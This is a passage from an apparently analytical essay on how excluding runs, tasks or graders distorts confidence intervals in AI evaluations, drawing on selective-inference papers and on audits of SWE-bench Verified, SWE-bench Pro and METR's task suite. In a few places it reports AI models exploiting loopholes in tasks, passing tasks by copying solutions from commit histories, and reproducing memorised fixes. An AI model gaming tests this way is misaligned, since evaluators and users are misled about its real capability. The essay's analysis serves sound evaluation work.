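Chen and Bien's first demonstration used 19 ordinary points and one shifted upwards by varying amounts. They dropped the point with the largest Cook's distance, fitted a line to the rest, and repeated this 2,000 times for each size of shift. When the shift was large, both the naive and the corrected intervals had 95% coverage. As the shift shrank, the naive intervals' coverage fell below 95%, while the corrected intervals' coverage stayed at 95%. With a small shift, the rule will often drop an ordinary point and leave the outlier in.

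In a larger simulation with 100 observations and ten predictors, Chen and Bien shifted three observations up and two down, by between two and six standard deviations. They tried four cutoffs for Cook's distance, again with 2,000 repetitions of each combination, and estimated σ from the data. Only the corrected intervals had the intended 95% coverage, but they were generally wider than the naive ones.

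Their real examples show how much a correction can change a conclusion. In one, they tested whether certified green buildings have higher rents, and the rule dropped 390 of the 7,820 buildings. The naive p-value (the chance of a result at least this extreme if certification made no difference) was 0.000005. After correction it was 0.0004 or 0.039, depending on how they handled the unknown σ.

Another example used the record times of 35 Scottish hill races. With one cutoff, the exclusion rule dropped four races, and the corrected p-value for the effect of distance on record time was 0.12, compared with a naive p-value of less than one in a trillion. Longer races clearly take longer, so in this case the correction discarded nearly all of the evidence for a real effect. Chen and Bien acknowledge the loss of power, especially when σ is unknown, and suggest that it may come from conditioning on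 too much.

### Rules that have no simple formula

*Conditional Selective Inference for Robust Regression and Outlier Detection* (Tsukurimichi, Inatsu and colleagues, 2022) extends the method to rules based on robust regression, which is less sensitive to extreme scores. One version, least-absolute-deviation regression, gives the median when there are no predictors, so the extension covers a rule such as "drop any score more than ten points from the median". It also covers dropping a fixed number of the scores furthest from the median.

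These rules don't reduce to one set of quadratic inequalities, so the algorithm uses the fact that the fitted values change piecewise linearly as the data move along a line. It follows the fitted values from one linear piece to the next to find exactly where the exclusions change. For Huber regression, this method conditions on less information than Chen and Bien's approach, which gives it more power.

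Tsukurimichi and colleagues mainly test whether a dropped point really was an outlier. Because the point was found by searching the data, the test has to account for that search. The traditional method is a Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted error rate by the number of possible choices. Five runs can be dropped from 100 in about 75 million ways, so this correction would make it nearly impossible to confirm an outlier.

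For rules with no formula at all, Liu and Panigrahi (2025), in *Flexible Selective Inference with Flow-based Transport Maps*, use simulation. Applied to exclusions, their method would work like this:

1. Choose many plausible values for the true score and simulate a dataset from each.
2. Run the exclusion procedure on every simulated dataset and keep the datasets in which it makes the same exclusions as in the real one.
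3. Train a normalizing flow, a neural network that learns a reversible transformation, to convert the ordinary distribution of the average into its distribution among the datasets that remain.
4. Apply the transformation in reverse to the observed average, and use the standard method on the result.

The coverage is at least 95% minus √(ε/2), where ε measures how far the learned distribution is from the correct one (the Kullback-Leibler divergence). An ε of 0.005 could lower coverage by up to five percentage points.

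Finding enough matching datasets is harder. If a rule drops five of 100 similar runs, a simulated dataset will lose the same five less than once in 75 million attempts. Liu and Panigrahi suggest holding more of the data fixed, which makes a match more likely but may reduce power. For a plain average, the evaluators could hold everything fixed except the average of the kept scores, as Chen and Bien do. Then, instead of using a neural network, they could move the kept scores up and down together in small steps, rerun the exclusion program each time, and record where the exclusions stay the same. This would work even for a rule that repeats the two-standard-deviation cutoff until it excludes no more runs.

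### What evaluators need to know

All of these methods require an exactly stated rule, because the calculation depends on what the evaluators would have done with data they never saw. In the hill-race example, two cutoffs for Cook's distance dropped the same three races, and the naive p-value for the effect of climbing was 0.000009 with both, but the corrected p-values were 0.059 and 0.025. A report that lists the dropped runs but not the cutoff therefore doesn't contain enough information for a correction.

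Human reviewers rarely follow a rule this exact. Chen and Bien give "make plots and inspect by eye" as an example of a procedure for which the necessary distribution may be impossible to obtain. In principle, reviewers could judge thousands of simulated datasets, but they would have to treat each one as real. An AI reviewer is easier to rerun, and Liu and Panigrahi's method allows the reviewer's decisions to be somewhat random. However, reviewers usually read transcripts, and nobody has a probability model that can generate realistic transcripts for an AI with a 55% pass rate instead of a 60% one. But reviewers who judge each transcript separately by criteria fixed beforehand are applying a per-run rule, which needs no such correction.

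The methods also require a probability model for the scores. Scores from complete passes through a benchmark fit a normal distribution fairly well, since each is an average over many tasks. Scores from single pass-or-fail runs don't, and Chen and Bien's method can't vary them continuously because each has to be 0 or 1.

Evaluators can still correct the interval for pass-or-fail scores when selection depends on the total. Suppose they publish a result only if a model passes at least 60 of 100 tasks, and it passes 62. They can replace the truncated normal with a truncated binomial, which gives the chance of each number of passes from 60 upwards. The corrected interval is about 20% to 71%, compared with a Wilson interval of 52% to 71%. The lower end is much lower because 62 is very close to the cutoff.

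Repeated runs of the same task cause a different problem, because Chen and Bien's model requires independent errors with equal variance. Averaging the runs within each task helps with the dependence, but the averages still have unequal variances, since results are noisier on a task the AI model passes half the time than on one it nearly always passes. The averages also have different expected values, so the mean-shift model can't distinguish a broken task from a hard one.

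Tsukurimichi and colleagues allow correlated errors if the correlations are known or can be estimated from independent data. Evaluators might estimate them from an earlier model's runs on the same benchmark, but they would have to assume the new model's results are correlated in the same way. METR's time horizon is further from the standard setting because it comes from a fitted curve. A simulation could use that curve to generate passes and failures, with extra terms for families of similar tasks.

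Finally, the correction requires a value for σ, the standard deviation of the scores. Suppose the dropped score in the ten-run example was 55. The nine kept scores have a standard deviation of 1.6, which is probably too low because the rule removed an extreme score. All ten have a standard deviation of 2.3, which is too high if the 55 was a real outlier. The lower end of the corrected interval is 59.4 if σ is 1.6 and 58.2 if it is 2.3. The same change in σ would move the lower end of the naive interval by only half a point. When σ is unknown, Chen and Bien's exact method produces tests but no confidence intervals. For intervals they use an estimate of σ, which worked well in their simulations with 100 observations but would be much less reliable with ten.

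### Long intervals and missed outliers

A corrected interval can be too long to be useful. Kivaranovic and Leeb (2018), in *On the length of post-model-selection confidence intervals conditional on polyhedral constraints*, proved that its expected length is infinite whenever the truncated distribution is bounded above or below. Publishing only positive gains bounds the distribution below at zero. If the true gain is zero, half of the published corrected intervals are longer than 7.5 points and one in 100 is longer than 290, compared with 3.9 points for the naive interval.

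If the possible averages extend without limit in both directions with a gap in between, the corrected interval can't be longer than the naive interval's length plus the width of the gap. In the ten-run example, the limit is 2.6 + 9.3 = 11.9 points. But if the same rule had dropped one high score and one low score, the interval's length would have no limit. When the average of the other eight is far enough from the two extreme scores, those scores are close together by comparison, and the rule keeps both. The possible averages are therefore bounded above and below, so the expected length is infinite.

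The correction also does not account for outliers that the rule misses. Suppose the rule kept another run whose expected score a fault had lowered by ten points. The average expected score of the nine kept runs would then be 1.1 points too low, and the corrected interval would cover this lower average 95% of the time. Chen and Bien prove that coverage of the true average approaches 95% as the sample grows if the rule's probability of catching every outlier approaches one. Wrongly dropping an ordinary run is less serious, because the correction allows for it.

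### Why splitting the data is not a simple alternative

In many selection problems, analysts can avoid these calculations by using half the data to make the choice and the other half to compute the interval. Chen and Bien point out that this doesn't carry over to outliers in an obvious way. Finding the bad runs in the first half doesn't identify those in the second half, so they remain in the data used to compute the interval.

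Splitting the runs in half can work if the first half is used to set a rule for excluding runs, rather than to list which runs to exclude. For example, evaluators could use 50 runs to set score limits, then drop any of the other 50 that fall outside them. The naive interval for the second half is valid because the rule was fixed beforehand and applies to each run separately. However, evaluators would lose half their data, and the interval would estimate the average of scores within those limits.

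Data fission, another approach, splits each score rather than the set of runs. For each run, the evaluators draw random noise with the same standard deviation as the scores, then add it to the score to make one copy and subtract it to make another. If the scores are normal and their standard deviation is known, the two copies are independent. The evaluators use the first copy to decide which runs to drop and the second to compute the average and interval. A run that collapsed will usually look bad in both copies, so the evaluators can still remove it.

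The extra noise makes the interval 1.41 times as wide. For nine kept runs with σ = 2, it would extend 1.8 points to each side instead of 1.3. A repeat analysis with new noise might also drop different runs. *Infer-and-widen, or not?* (2024) compared fission with widening the standard intervals to allow for selection. Fission gave much narrower intervals when the selection was choosing the highest of several noisy estimates.

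### Intervals that allow for any exclusion rule

Evaluators who can't state their selection rule can make the interval wide enough for every rule they might have used. In the lecture notes *Selective Inference*, García Rasines proves that an interval procedure is valid under every possible selection rule exactly when its intervals are simultaneous, meaning that there is at least a 95% chance that all of them contain their targets. The proof uses a rule that always picks a target whose interval doesn't contain it. An evaluator would need to know the true values to follow that rule, which is why simultaneous intervals are usually wider than necessary.

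Suppose evaluators have 100 independent, normally distributed scores with a known standard deviation, and may drop up to five for any reason. They distort the average most by dropping the five lowest or the five highest, which moves it by about 0.11 standard deviations. An interval that allows for this must extend about 3.0 standard errors to each side instead of 1.96. A Bonferroni correction for 75 million possible choices would require 6.2, because it doesn't account for how much the choices overlap.

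A multiplier of 3.0 widens the interval fairly modestly, given that evaluators don't have to describe the rule for excluding runs, and it would also cover exclusions made by human reviewers. The method still requires normal scores and a known variance, and the multiplier grows with the number of runs that evaluators may drop.

For pass-or-fail scores, the worst-case bounds serve the same purpose. In the example with 60 passes among 95 kept runs, the evaluators can count all five dropped runs as failures to get the lower end of the interval and as passes to get the upper end. The resulting interval is 50.4% to 74.3%, compared with 53.5% to 72.9% for the naive one. This wider interval is valid for the pass rate over all runs, regardless of how the evaluators chose which five to drop.

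### Is conditional coverage worth the cost?

Simultaneous intervals have the right coverage on average over repeated evaluations, but not necessarily among the evaluations that lead to a particular selection. Neufeld, Perry and Witten (2026), in *Inference conditional on selection*, give an example in which one candidate has a true value of 4 and the rest have a true value of 0. Each estimate has a standard error of 1, and the analyst reports an interval only for the candidate with the highest estimate. Over 2,000 simulations, Bonferroni-corrected 90% intervals contained that candidate's true value 98% of the time. In the simulations where a candidate with a true value of 0 had the highest estimate, the corrected intervals contained the true value only 81% of the time, and uncorrected intervals never contained it.

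Neufeld and colleagues prefer conditional coverage. They argue that a government adopting the programme that did best in a trial needs an accurate estimate of its effect, particularly if the programme wasn't really the best. With an unconditional method, an analyst who picks the wrong programme is also more likely to be wrong about its effect. But they accept that requiring conditional coverage can leave almost no power, and that a more modest goal may then be more realistic.

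Goeman and Solari (2024), in *On selection and conditioning in multiple testing and selective inference*, object that conditioning discards information. Suppose an analyst looks only at results with a p-value below 0.1. The conditional correction multiplies each of those p-values by ten, so 0.004 becomes 0.04, because the analyst has used part of the evidence to choose the result and can't use it again. Goeman and Solari argue that the choice and the test belong to a single procedure, since the same analyst controls both. On this view, there is always an unconditional procedure at least as powerful as the conditional one, because the conditional procedure meets the weaker unconditional standard and may leave room for improvement.

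In one simulation, up to ten of 100 hypotheses were false and the analyst tested only the one with the smallest p-value. The unconditional test rejected that hypothesis more often than the conditional test in every scenario. But in a dataset where all the other p-values are close to 1, the conditional test can reject the hypothesis when the unconditional one doesn't.

For dropped runs, Goeman and Solari seem to have the stronger case. Neufeld and colleagues' argument depends on the selection changing the question, as it does when a different programme wins. Evaluators who drop a run normally still want to know the same model's average score. They can therefore treat the exclusion and the average as one procedure and ask how often its intervals contain that score. The trimmed mean and a bootstrap that repeats the exclusion in each resample both do this without a mean-shift model or a known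 σ. Conditioning is more attractive when evaluators have good reason to think the dropped runs were faulty and the only doubt is whether the rule also removed some ordinary ones.

### Corrections in AI evaluation so far

AI evaluators don't seem to have used selective inference to correct a confidence interval for dropped runs, although there could be an overlooked example in a technical appendix. The closest work, from 2026, corrects for choosing among models or prompts.

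*When the Winner's Curse Protects* (Chen and Li, 2026) considers developers who pick the best of several versions of a model on a set of test questions, train it further, and want to know whether the update helped. The winning version's score is probably too high, because luck helped it win. Developers usually discard those results and test the model from before and after the update on new questions. Chen and Li show that developers can safely reuse the old results, because inflating the old version's score makes an improvement harder to demonstrate.

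Their test uses only the questions on which the two versions differ. If the update fixed 15 answers and broke five, the p-value is the chance of at least 15 heads in 20 tosses of a fair coin, or 0.021. They prove that, whichever version won, a useless or harmful update passes the test at most 5% of the time. The proof covers pass-or-fail scores without a normal approximation and allows any correlation between versions on the same question. The developers must fix the plan for updating each version before seeing the test results. With 256 new model calls, they can compare the two versions on 256 questions instead of 128.

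Similar reasoning can help with exclusions. If a review can remove only passing runs, it can only lower the score, so the lower end of the naive interval is still a cautious estimate of what the model can do, but the upper end may be too low.

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) use data splitting in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*. They start with a shortlist of prompts from an earlier search, then repeatedly divide a separate set of questions in two, using one part to weight the prompts and the other to score the result. They then bootstrap over the questions to get the interval. This works for prompts because every prompt can be tried on new questions, whereas a crashed or suspicious run happened only once.

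Sometimes nobody outside the company knows how much selection it did. Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, calculate how many versions a company could have tested privately with its published lead still holding up after correction. The answer depends on how similar the versions are, because testing near-identical versions is less likely to produce a high score by chance. In their scenarios, 27 related versions needed the same correction as 5 to 19 independent ones.

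They also checked 394 claims that one model on a public leaderboard was better than the next. In 391 cases, the lead was too small to be statistically convincing even before any correction for selection.

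## Removing tasks or graders instead of runs

Removing a task takes out every run on it, and removing a grader takes out every mark that grader gave. Either can change a score much more than dropping a few crashed runs, and whether evaluators notice a fault in a task or grader often depends on the results.

### What goes with a task

Suppose a benchmark has 200 tasks with eight runs each, and the model's chances of passing are spread evenly between 0 and 1 across tasks. The standard error for accuracy on tasks of this kind is 2.28 points. Removing 20 tasks removes 160 runs and raises the standard error to 2.41 points. Removing 160 runs spread evenly across all the tasks would raise it only to 2.31, because every task would still have about seven runs.

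Removing tasks also changes what the score measures, because the 180 remaining tasks are a sample only of tasks that would pass the same check. If the model averaged 30% on the 20 removed tasks and 60% on the rest, its score rises from 57% to 60%.

Removing the 20 tasks is an improvement if they were impossible for reasons unrelated to programming, but more debatable if their instructions were merely vague. Real bug reports are often vague, and a benchmark without vague tasks gives less evidence of how a model would handle them.

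Repairing a task keeps it in the suite, but evaluators then have to rerun every model on it. When METR revised its suite in January 2026, it removed 15 of its 170 tasks and updated 53.

### Auditing only the failures

Reviewers can find some faults by comparing a task's instructions with its tests, without knowing whether a model passed. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a task to make a diagram tool read Python type hints. The hidden tests import a function called get_annotation, a name that isn't in the instructions, so a correct solution that uses a different name fails.

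OpenAI built SWE-bench Verified in 2024 by having three experts independently check each of 1,699 problems from the original SWE-bench. The resulting benchmark has 500 problems. If reviewers judge each task by its own content and fixed criteria, the review is equivalent to a per-run rule, and the usual interval is valid for the tasks that pass.

Evaluators find other faults only when they investigate why a model failed. Suppose a model attempts 200 tasks once each, passing 120 and failing 80. The evaluators audit the 80 failed tasks, find that 20 are faulty, and remove them. The score rises from 60% to 120 out of 180, or 66.7%. But they audited none of the passed tasks. If those are faulty at the same rate, one in four, a full audit would remove another 30 and leave 90 passes out of 150, or 60% again.

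The naive interval around 66.7% is 59.8% to 73.6%, which barely includes 60%. If the same one-sided audit were repeated many times, the naive interval would include 60% only about half the time.

What a full audit would find depends on the fault rate among the passed tasks:

| Passed tasks that are faulty | Tasks removed by a full audit | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20 | 66.7% |
| 10% | 32 | 64.3% |
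| 25% | 50 | 60.0% |
| 40% | 68 | 54.5% |

The top row is correct if every fault makes its task impossible. Nobody can pass an impossible task, so auditing only the failures saves work without missing any faults. The bottom row is plausible if the usual fault is a weak test that accepts incomplete solutions. Most benchmarks probably have both kinds of fault. *Automated Benchmark Auditing* found that scores rose after an audit on all five of its benchmarks, but a rise like this could come from removing impossible tasks or from checking failures more closely than passes.

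Evaluators who can't audit all 120 passed tasks can audit a random sample. If 4 out of 40 are faulty, the best estimate is that 12 of the 120 are faulty, and removing them gives a score of 64.3%. The Wilson interval for 4 out of 40 is 4% to 23%, which corresponds to a score between 60.6% and 65.8%, so 40 reviews are enough to show that the original 66.7% is probably too high. This range doesn't include uncertainty from the choice of tasks or luck in the runs.

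### OpenAI's two audits

OpenAI returned to SWE-bench Verified in February 2026, after progress had slowed and the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the models or the tasks.

OpenAI audited 138 of the 500 tasks, chosen because its o3 model did not consistently solve them over 64 runs. At least six experienced software engineers independently reviewed each task, and another team rechecked every problem they flagged. The reviewers found serious faults in 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%). In 49 of these, the tests required implementation details that the instructions didn't specify. In 26, the tests checked for features that weren't in the instructions. The other seven had miscellaneous faults.

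The 59.4% figure applies only to tasks that o3 found hard. Across the whole benchmark, the audit shows that at least 82 of 500 tasks (16.4%) are faulty. It doesn't show how many of the 362 tasks outside the hard group have tests that are too easy to satisfy.

OpenAI also found reason to doubt some of the passes. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of them required a parameter called edit_only that the instructions did not specify, and the model's written reasoning included information about the parameter from the software's release notes. Every leading model that OpenAI tested could reproduce the original human fix or exact details of the problem statement for certain tasks, so some of the benchmark was in every model's training data.

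Removing the 82 tasks could therefore have changed how the models ranked. Suppose two models each pass 400 of the 500 tasks. One passes none of the 82 faulty tasks, and the other passes 31 of them from memory. After the removal, the first scores 400 out of 418, or 95.7%, and the second scores 369 out of 418, or 88.3%.

OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores instead of publishing a score without the faulty tasks, and advised other developers to stop too. That seems right, because removing those tasks would not have addressed memorised solutions to the sound ones. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, but withdrew the recommendation after auditing that benchmark too.

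The second audit looked both for tasks that fail correct solutions and for tasks that pass incorrect ones. An automated filter read the instructions, the tests and the models' attempts, and flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. Investigator agents and a researcher, who made the final decision, judged 200 of these to be broken, while a separate review with five engineers per task put the number at 249. The two reviews disagreed most about tests that let incomplete fixes pass. OpenAI reports that human reviewers chose this label most often for 9.4% of the benchmark, compared with 4.1% for the agents. An audit of failures alone would have missed nearly all of these tasks.

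OpenAI's reviewers didn't check the 445 tasks that the filter left unflagged, some of which may also be broken. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes an audit of the whole set that found 15% to 24% of tasks unsolvable. That is lower than OpenAI's estimate of about 30%, but it counts only tasks whose flaws make them too hard. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the testing company Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models passed tasks by copying solutions from the projects' commit histories.

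### METR's changes to its task suite

METR's revision, Time Horizon 1.1, removed 15 tasks and added 73. METR says the tasks it removed or updated generally had confusing descriptions, scoring errors, or loopholes that made them easy to cheat on. Confusing descriptions mostly cause undeserved failures and loopholes cause undeserved passes, so these flaws don't all bias scores in the same direction.

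The estimated time horizons of two GPT-4 versions fell by 35% and 57%, while those of Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 rose by 11% and 55%. Lower estimates for old models and higher ones for new models made progress since 2023 look faster, with the time horizon doubling every 131 days on the new suite, compared with 165 days on the old one. METR also changed its evaluation software, which it thinks had a relatively small effect. It published only the combined result of these changes, so the effect of removing 15 tasks is unknown, though adding 73 probably mattered more.

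METR points out that most of the new estimates lie within the old confidence intervals. This is weak reassurance, because those intervals describe how much an estimate would vary with an entirely new set of tasks, as METR notes, and 102 of the 170 tasks had not changed. Even so, the new estimate for one version of GPT-4, 3.6 minutes, fell below its old interval of 4.0 to 16.1 minutes.

METR had no rigid criteria for selecting the new tasks, so it thinks they probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty. It accepts that this slightly changes the quantity it estimates, but it considers the new suite better and the change worth making.

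In a later check, METR recalculated the time horizons without the public tasks, about 15% of the suite, because a model might have seen them in training. For most models, the 50% time horizon rose or fell by 5% to 10%. For Claude Opus 4.6, it fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes.

METR suspects that the fall occurred mainly because removing the public tasks took away optimisation problems, at which Opus 4.6 is unusually good, although memorisation would also explain it. The public tasks include all five from RE-Bench, a set of research engineering problems in which the model has to optimise something. Opus 4.6 passed four of these in 86% to 100% of its runs, while Opus 4.5 passed the same four in 0% to 50%. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and Opus 4.6 also does well on optimisation problems elsewhere.

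Whether a task is public doesn't depend on any model's score, so the usual interval is valid for the private tasks. But removing tasks by a rule that doesn't depend on scores can still change an estimate by 40% when the removed tasks are all of one kind and few others in the suite are as long.

### When the same removal keeps a comparison fair

Removing a task or grader for every model avoids the imbalance that comes from discarding one model's cheating runs. Evaluators often defend removals by saying they applied them to every model, but that doesn't help if they used one model's results to choose which tasks to check.

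Suppose models A and B each pass 120 of 200 tasks. Both pass 80, both fail 40, and each passes 40 that the other fails. A quarter of the tasks are faulty, regardless of which models pass them.

| Tasks audited | Tasks removed | A's score | B's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 60.0% | 60.0% |
| The 80 that A failed | 20 | 66.7% | 61.1% |
| The 120 that either failed | 30 | 64.7% | 64.7% |
| The 40 that both failed | 10 | 63.2% | 63.2% |
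| All 200 | 50 | 60.0% | 60.0% |

Auditing only A's failures gives A a lead of 5.6 points over an equally good model, even though the evaluators removed the same 20 tasks for both. A company could produce this lead in good faith by investigating its own model's failures and then publishing a cleaned-up benchmark. Auditing both models' failures keeps them tied but makes both scores too high. A third model whose failures were not audited would be at a disadvantage.

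B's score also rises slightly in the second row, because models tend to fail the same tasks. If B's failures had been unrelated to A's, the two would have shared 32 failures and B would have stayed at 60%. Using an older model to choose which tasks to audit, as OpenAI did with o3, therefore reduces the bias for newer models but does not remove it.

Removing tasks that every model failed is the safest removal for comparing models. Each model keeps the same number of passes, so their ranking can't change. Any lead in percentage points grows slightly because there are fewer tasks in total. For example, a model with 130 passes leads one with 120 by 5.0 points on 200 tasks and by 5.3 points on 190. A test that uses only the tasks on which the two models differ gives the same p-value before and after the removal.

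METR re-estimated 14 models on its new suite, so those 14 are comparable with one another. Its long-run trend also includes GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, for which it had only the old estimates, so the trend combines two slightly different quantities.

### The closest two of three

Removing graders raises a problem that chemists and engineers met long ago. A laboratory measures something three times, then averages the two closest readings and leaves out the third. Lieblein (1952) worked out the statistical properties of such pairs in *Properties of certain statistics involving closest pair in sample of 3 observations*.

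Suppose the three readings have independent, normally distributed errors with standard deviation σ, and none of them is a mistake. The average of all three has a variance of 0.33σ², and the average of two readings taken without a third has a variance of 0.50σ². The average of the closest two out of three has a variance of 0.64σ², so choosing the pair that agrees is worse than never taking the third reading. Two readings often land close together on the same side of the true value, and the laboratory then discards the reading that would have pulled the average back.

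The closest two readings differ by only 0.45σ on average, compared with 1.13σ for two ordinary readings. The usual formula applied to the closest pair therefore estimates the variance of their average at 0.09σ², about a seventh of the true variance. A 95% interval contains the true value only about 86% of the time, even with the very large *t* multiplier that two readings require (12.7).

Many laboratories take a third reading only when the first two disagree, then average it with the nearer one. Visagie and Lombard (2019), in *On the conditional distribution of the mean of the two closest*, examined this rule for cases where the first two readings were far apart purely by chance. With normal errors, the estimates cluster at two values, one on each side of the true value, because the first two readings usually lie on opposite sides of it and the third determines which side the estimate falls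 on. With Laplace errors, which have a sharper peak and heavier tails, the estimates cluster at the true value. Evaluators use the same rule when they call in a third grader only for disputed scores and average the two closest scores.

Dropping the odd reading makes sense if gross mistakes are common enough. Anscombe (1960), in *Rejection of Outliers*, argued that "rejection rules are not significance tests but insurance policies". On that view, the laboratory accepts a rise in variance from 0.33σ² to 0.64σ², whether or not a mistake occurs, in return for protection against gross mistakes. That is a large increase to accept when mistakes are rare.

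### Dropping the grader who disagrees

The effect on agreement is even stronger for pass-or-fail marks. Suppose three graders each mark 80% of answers correctly, independently of one another. Any two of them agree on 68% of answers. With only two possible marks, at least two of the three always agree, so if the evaluators keep an agreeing pair for each answer, agreement rises to 100%. The pair's verdict is the majority vote, which is right about 90% of the time. The evaluators can use that verdict, but the 100% agreement is meaningless because they chose each pair for agreeing.

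Dropping one grader from the whole evaluation has the same effect, but milder. If these three graders mark 120 answers and the evaluators drop whoever agrees least with the others, agreement between the remaining two averages about 71% instead of 68%, even though all three are equally good. Casu and colleagues dropped the one of six graders who agreed least with the rest, so the agreement among the other five is probably somewhat inflated, even if the dropped grader really was less careful.

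Removing a grader can also change the score itself. Suppose six graders mark the same runs, and five of them give pass rates of 59%, 60%, 60%, 61% and 62%, while the sixth gives 45%. Dropping the sixth raises the average from 57.8% to 60.4%. The sixth grader may be careless, or may be the only one who noticed that many of the solutions don't work. An interval that resamples only tasks does not account for the choice to drop that grader.

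Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, shows how much results can depend on which graders are kept. Two panels rated the same 1,600 summaries. An AI judge's scores correlated 0.43 to 0.61 with the three experts and only 0.03 to 0.07 with the five crowdworkers. The crowdworkers' combined ratings were nonetheless reliable, and the experts predicted them no better than the AI judge did. The crowdworkers therefore seem to have been consistently measuring something different from what the experts measured, and a check of internal agreement would not have excluded either panel.

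The same thing happens when evaluators filter AI judges. *AltRA-Test* (2026), which proposes a test of whether an AI judge can replace a human annotator, simulated a larger and a smaller group of people with different views. A judge that followed the larger group usually passed, but one that followed the smaller group rarely did when the larger group dominated the pool, even though it represented the smaller group's views accurately. A judge that answers at random can also pass when people hardly agree with one another, so the paper recommends using the test only if human agreement is at least 0.2, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

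Evaluators can also bias measured agreement through their choice of items. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) points out that selecting items on which human raters disagree tends to lower the measured agreement among those raters, which makes an AI judge look better by comparison. Its remedy needs at least six raters, divided into two separate groups of three. Evaluators sort the items using one group's ratings and score the judge against the median of the other group's ratings. This split works because several people rated each item.

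A one-sided review of graders resembles a one-sided audit of tasks. In the second round of *DyMT-ESB* (2026), a study of social bias in chatbots, annotators reviewed only the cases where their labels differed from the AI judge's. They saw the judge's label and its reasons, then decided whether the label was acceptable. Suppose a judge and a human agree on 80 of 100 items, and the human accepts the judge's label on 15 of the other 20. Agreement then appears to be 95%, but nobody has checked the 80 for shared mistakes. *DyMT-ESB* warns against treating its second round as an independent measure of agreement.

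Replacing a grader can still be justified. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) used a language model as one of two annotators, then replaced it with a person. In 50 judgements, the model had never used two of the five labels. After the replacement, agreement between the annotators on the five-level scale rose from 0.42 to 0.54, measured by Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance. The paper reports the same main result with either annotator, 11 corrections in one arm of the experiment and none in the other, so that finding doesn't depend on whether the replacement was fair.

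### Known answers and models of grader error

It is better to exclude graders based on their accuracy on a separate set of items with known answers. Suppose each grader marks 50 such items, mixed in with the real ones, and the evaluators decide beforehand to drop anyone who gets fewer than 40 right. A grader who is 90% accurate has about a 1% chance of failing, while one who is 70% accurate has a 92% chance. Whether a grader stays doesn't depend on the other graders or on the marks that make up the score. A grader who disagrees with the others but is right will probably pass, and five graders who share a blind spot can all fail if the test items cover it.

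That condition is hard to meet. Items with undisputed answers tend to be easy, so graders may do well on them and badly on the rest. Someone also has to decide what the known answers are, and published test items may have been in an AI grader's training data.

Proschan's *How to Decide Objectively Whether an Outlying Observation Should Be Rejected* gives advice about measurements that carries over well to tasks and graders. Experimenters should reject an observation outright if they know a mistake occurred, and use a statistical test only if they don't know. They should judge a suspicious reading by the variability in past data if they have any, because a few new readings give little information about what is normal. They should also apply the test every time, so that they don't reject some outliers while keeping equally extreme ones they never tested. Under the first rule, a grader can be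 removed outright for marking the wrong file, but not merely for being stricter than the others.

Evaluators can also keep every grader and correct for their errors. If a grader passes 90% of correct solutions and 20% of wrong ones, and passes 62% of all solutions, the true pass rate is (0.62 − 0.20) / (0.90 − 0.20), or 60%. With several graders, a statistical model can weight each mark by the grader's accuracy. If errors are independent, and graders are as accurate on correct solutions as on wrong ones, the right weight is the natural logarithm of the odds that the grader is right. Graders who are 90%, 80% and 60% accurate get weights of 2.2, 1.4 and 0.4. If the second and third both disagree with the first, the first grader's mark should therefore prevail, whereas a rule that dropped the grader in the minority would remove the most accurate one.

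Without known answers, the model estimates each grader's accuracy from how often graders agree. If all but one of the graders make the same mistake, the model will treat their answer as correct and underestimate the accuracy of the grader who was right. Estimating accuracy from items with known answers avoids this, and the bootstrap can resample those items just as it can resample known cases of cheating.

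If evaluators have neither known answers nor a model, they can at least report what happens when they leave out each grader in turn. *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (2026) kept all its annotators and reported this check for the agreement between them. Krippendorff's alpha, another measure that is 0 at chance and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.571 with everyone included and between 0.554 and 0.581 with any one person left out. Individual grades were therefore not very reliable, and no single annotator was the cause. The paper based its analysis on panel averages, which had a reliability of 0.80. Recalculating the capability score without each grader in turn would show whether it depends on one person's grades.

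## Rules chosen after the results, and fixing them in advance

An exclusion rule chosen after seeing the results can distort a confidence interval even when the rule is sensible and the evaluators are honest. They would have chosen a different rule if the scores had been different, and the usual formula for the interval doesn't account for that.

Suppose a model passes 60% of the time, and evaluators run it once on each of 1,000 independent tasks. The logs show ten kinds of minor irregularity, such as a slow connection or a late software update. Each kind occurred in a separate set of 50 runs, and none affected the results. If the evaluators had decided beforehand to keep all 1,000 runs, or to drop all 500 irregular ones, the score would average 60% and the interval would have its usual coverage.

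Instead, they look at each group of 50 and drop it if its pass rate is below the overall average, reasoning that the irregularity must have lowered it. This raises the score by about 1.8 points on average. The naive interval extends about 3.5 points to each side and contains the true rate of 60% only about 85% of the time. With four times as many runs and the same share of irregular ones, the bias and the interval's width would both halve, so coverage would stay the same.

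Searching only the failed runs for reasons to drop them is worse, because every dropped run is then a failure, which biases the score upwards. With more data, the interval narrows but this bias doesn't shrink, so coverage falls towards zero.

Choosing between two similar rules does much less harm. If each rule would drop a different five runs out of 100, for reasons unrelated to the score, reporting the higher result adds about 0.7 points on average, while the standard error is about 5 points. This bias grows with the number of rules the evaluators consider and the number of runs those rules would drop.

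### Evidence from psychology

Psychologists have studied this problem closely because their experiments involve many such choices. Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011), in *False-Positive Psychology*, showed that flexibility in collecting, analysing and reporting data can greatly increase the rate of false positives (findings of an effect that does not exist). They attribute this more to ambiguity and the wish for a significant result than to malice, since people easily justify the choice that suits them.

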